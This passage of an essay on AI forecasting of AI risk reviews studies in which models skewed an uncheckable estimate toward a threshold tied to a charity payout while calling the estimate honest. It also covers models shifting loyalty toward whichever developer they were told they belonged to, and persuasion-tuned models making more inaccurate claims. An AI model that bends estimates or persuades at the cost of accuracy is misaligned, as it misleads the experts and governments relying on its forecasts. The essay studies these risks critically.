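*Value Leakage* also shows how easily models can skew an estimate that nobody can check. Models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes after a user said that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on that side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning. An estimate of extinction risk involves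 even more assumptions that a model could adjust in this way.

The direction of any bias on AI risk is hard to guess. A company might prefer low estimates to reassure customers, or high ones to support its reputation for taking safety seriously. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has given an estimate of 25%, far above the experts' figures. Kauk found only modest differences between American and Chinese models, so there is little sign that national or commercial rivalry drives their answers. However, all the developers share an interest in the industry's success.

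An assistant's identity may also matter. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own developer with good qualities, but when told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they came to prefer Kingo's fictional developer. This suggests that an organisation's instructions could change an assistant's loyalties, perhaps by accident. Harford worries more broadly that powerful companies could use forecasts to influence the future as well as describe it.

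### More claims, less accuracy

A biased adviser does more damage if people find it convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how persuasive AI models are, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their mind. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

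The methods that persuaded more people also tended to make the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more convincing. People were persuaded more when models made more claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong.

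This is a particular danger for forecasts about AI risk. With those instructions, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation, and the study's conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Few experts could check that many claims in that time, especially outside their own field, so a long list of evidence might move a forecaster more than a short list of better evidence.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, while an assistant asked for a forecast has no such instruction. In *DeliberationBench*, where models had no side to argue, the shifts were smaller. A month after some of the conversations, only about 40% of the original effect remained. The experiments are better evidence of what could happen if a developer trained assistants to be convincing, or if users preferred convincing ones, than of what happens in an ordinary conversation.

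Later work gives more reason for caution. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled people, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that providing information changes attitudes but not behaviour. A probability estimate is closer to an attitude than to a behaviour, so providing information may shift forecasts especially easily. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views, and the warning helped them resist. A forecasting team could give its members a similar warning with almost no effort.

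### When experts at 1% and 20% hear 5%

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion. Five say 1% and five say 20%. The government can buy a safeguard for $6 billion that would certainly prevent the disaster. Before deciding, it could pay for a study that would show which group is right. All ten then consult the same model, whose estimate is 5%.

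| | Forecasts | Average | Cheaper choice without a study | Most the study seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 1% and 20% | 10.5% | Buy the safeguard | $2.5 billion |
| Everyone moves halfway | 3% and 12.5% | 7.75% | Buy the safeguard | $1.5 billion |
| Everyone adopts 5% | 5% | 5% | Don't buy it | Nothing |

The study is valuable because it could save the government from buying a safeguard it doesn't need. If the sceptics are right, the expected loss without the safeguard is $1 billion, so the government should not spend $6 billion on it. If the worried camp is right, the expected loss is $20 billion, and the government should buy it. If each camp is equally likely to be right, the expected cost with a study is $3.5 billion, compared with $6 billion for buying the safeguard immediately.

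If the government must decide today and trusts both camps equally, it needs only the original average of 10.5%, and knowing about the disagreement wouldn't change its choice. But if it hears only the new average of 7.75%, it has no reason to pay for research, because it can't see that anyone disagrees. If the experts adopt the model's 5%, the government also skips the safeguard. If the original split was the better guide, skipping the safeguard has an expected cost of $10.5 billion instead of $6 billion.

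The model's 5% could easily add no information to the two camps' forecasts. Their odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 4 have a geometric mean of about 1 to 20, or 4.8%, so a model that was given both camps' arguments and simply averaged their odds this way would also answer about 5%.

One new fact wouldn't usually give the experts good reason to settle on a forecast between their own if they agreed on what the fact meant. Evidence that is five times as likely if there will be no disaster as if there will be one would lower both forecasts, the worried camp's from 20% to about 5% and the sceptics' from 1% to 0.2%. The gap in percentage points would shrink, but the worried camp's estimate would still be more than 20 times the sceptics'.

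The sceptics would raise their forecasts and the worried camp would lower theirs only if each side learned something the other already knew. Suppose everyone would start at 5%, but the sceptics have independent evidence that cuts the odds to about a fifth of their starting value, and the worried camp has independent evidence that multiplies them by nearly five. Someone with both pieces of evidence should forecast about 4.6%. If the assistant passes each camp's evidence to the other, the camps are right to converge. But in the persuasion tournament, the camps had already heard each other's arguments for months, so missing evidence probably didn't explain most of their remaining disagreement.

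Narrowing also makes sense if some of the original spread was noise. An expert who meant 2% but misread the question and wrote 20% should correct it. Researchers can tell whether a revision was justified by asking the expert what changed their mind. A trial that the assistant found and the expert hadn't seen is a good reason, and the other experts can check it. An assistant's own estimate of 5% is a good reason only if the assistant has a record of accuracy on similar questions.

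### Near-term questions and distant ones

The case for using an assistant is strong for questions that resolve within about two years, because it can build a track record on them. Examples include whether AI will reach a certain benchmark score by next December and how many serious security incidents the leading companies will disclose. A team can score the assistant's forecasts on these questions, check whether they lean in one direction and correct for that. The assistant's low cost also matters most here, because a team needs many resolved questions to separate skill from luck.

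The team should track accuracy on questions about AI progress separately. AI forecasters, like people, have tended to underestimate that progress, so a good score on elections or interest rates is a poor guide to how well they predict it. If the experts write down their own forecasts before consulting the assistant, the team can also learn whether to give more weight to the experts or the assistant.

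The case for adopting an AI assistant's probability is weak for questions that won't resolve for decades. The probability may largely repeat the public debate, events won't reveal its errors in time, and the assistant's developer has an interest in what people believe. Experts can still use the assistant to find studies, catch contradictions or draft the strongest version of a view they reject, because they can check that work now. Decision-makers should also see each expert's unaided forecast, the reasons for any change and the remaining range of forecasts.

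An assistant could also look for questions that resolve sooner and on which the camps disagree. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends conditional questions especially for the distant future, where forecasts don't converge on their own. Questions that divide the camps are hard to find, since the most and least worried people in the 2022 tournament largely agreed about the short-term indicators they considered. Even an assistant with an excellent two-year record could be wrong about the long-term risk, because people with opposite views of that risk might have made the same two-year forecasts.

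Experts may benefit from making long-range forecasts themselves, even if nobody can score them. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If the same is true of forecasting AI risk, experts who leave these questions to a weekly dashboard would lose one of the few exercises that might help them understand each other.
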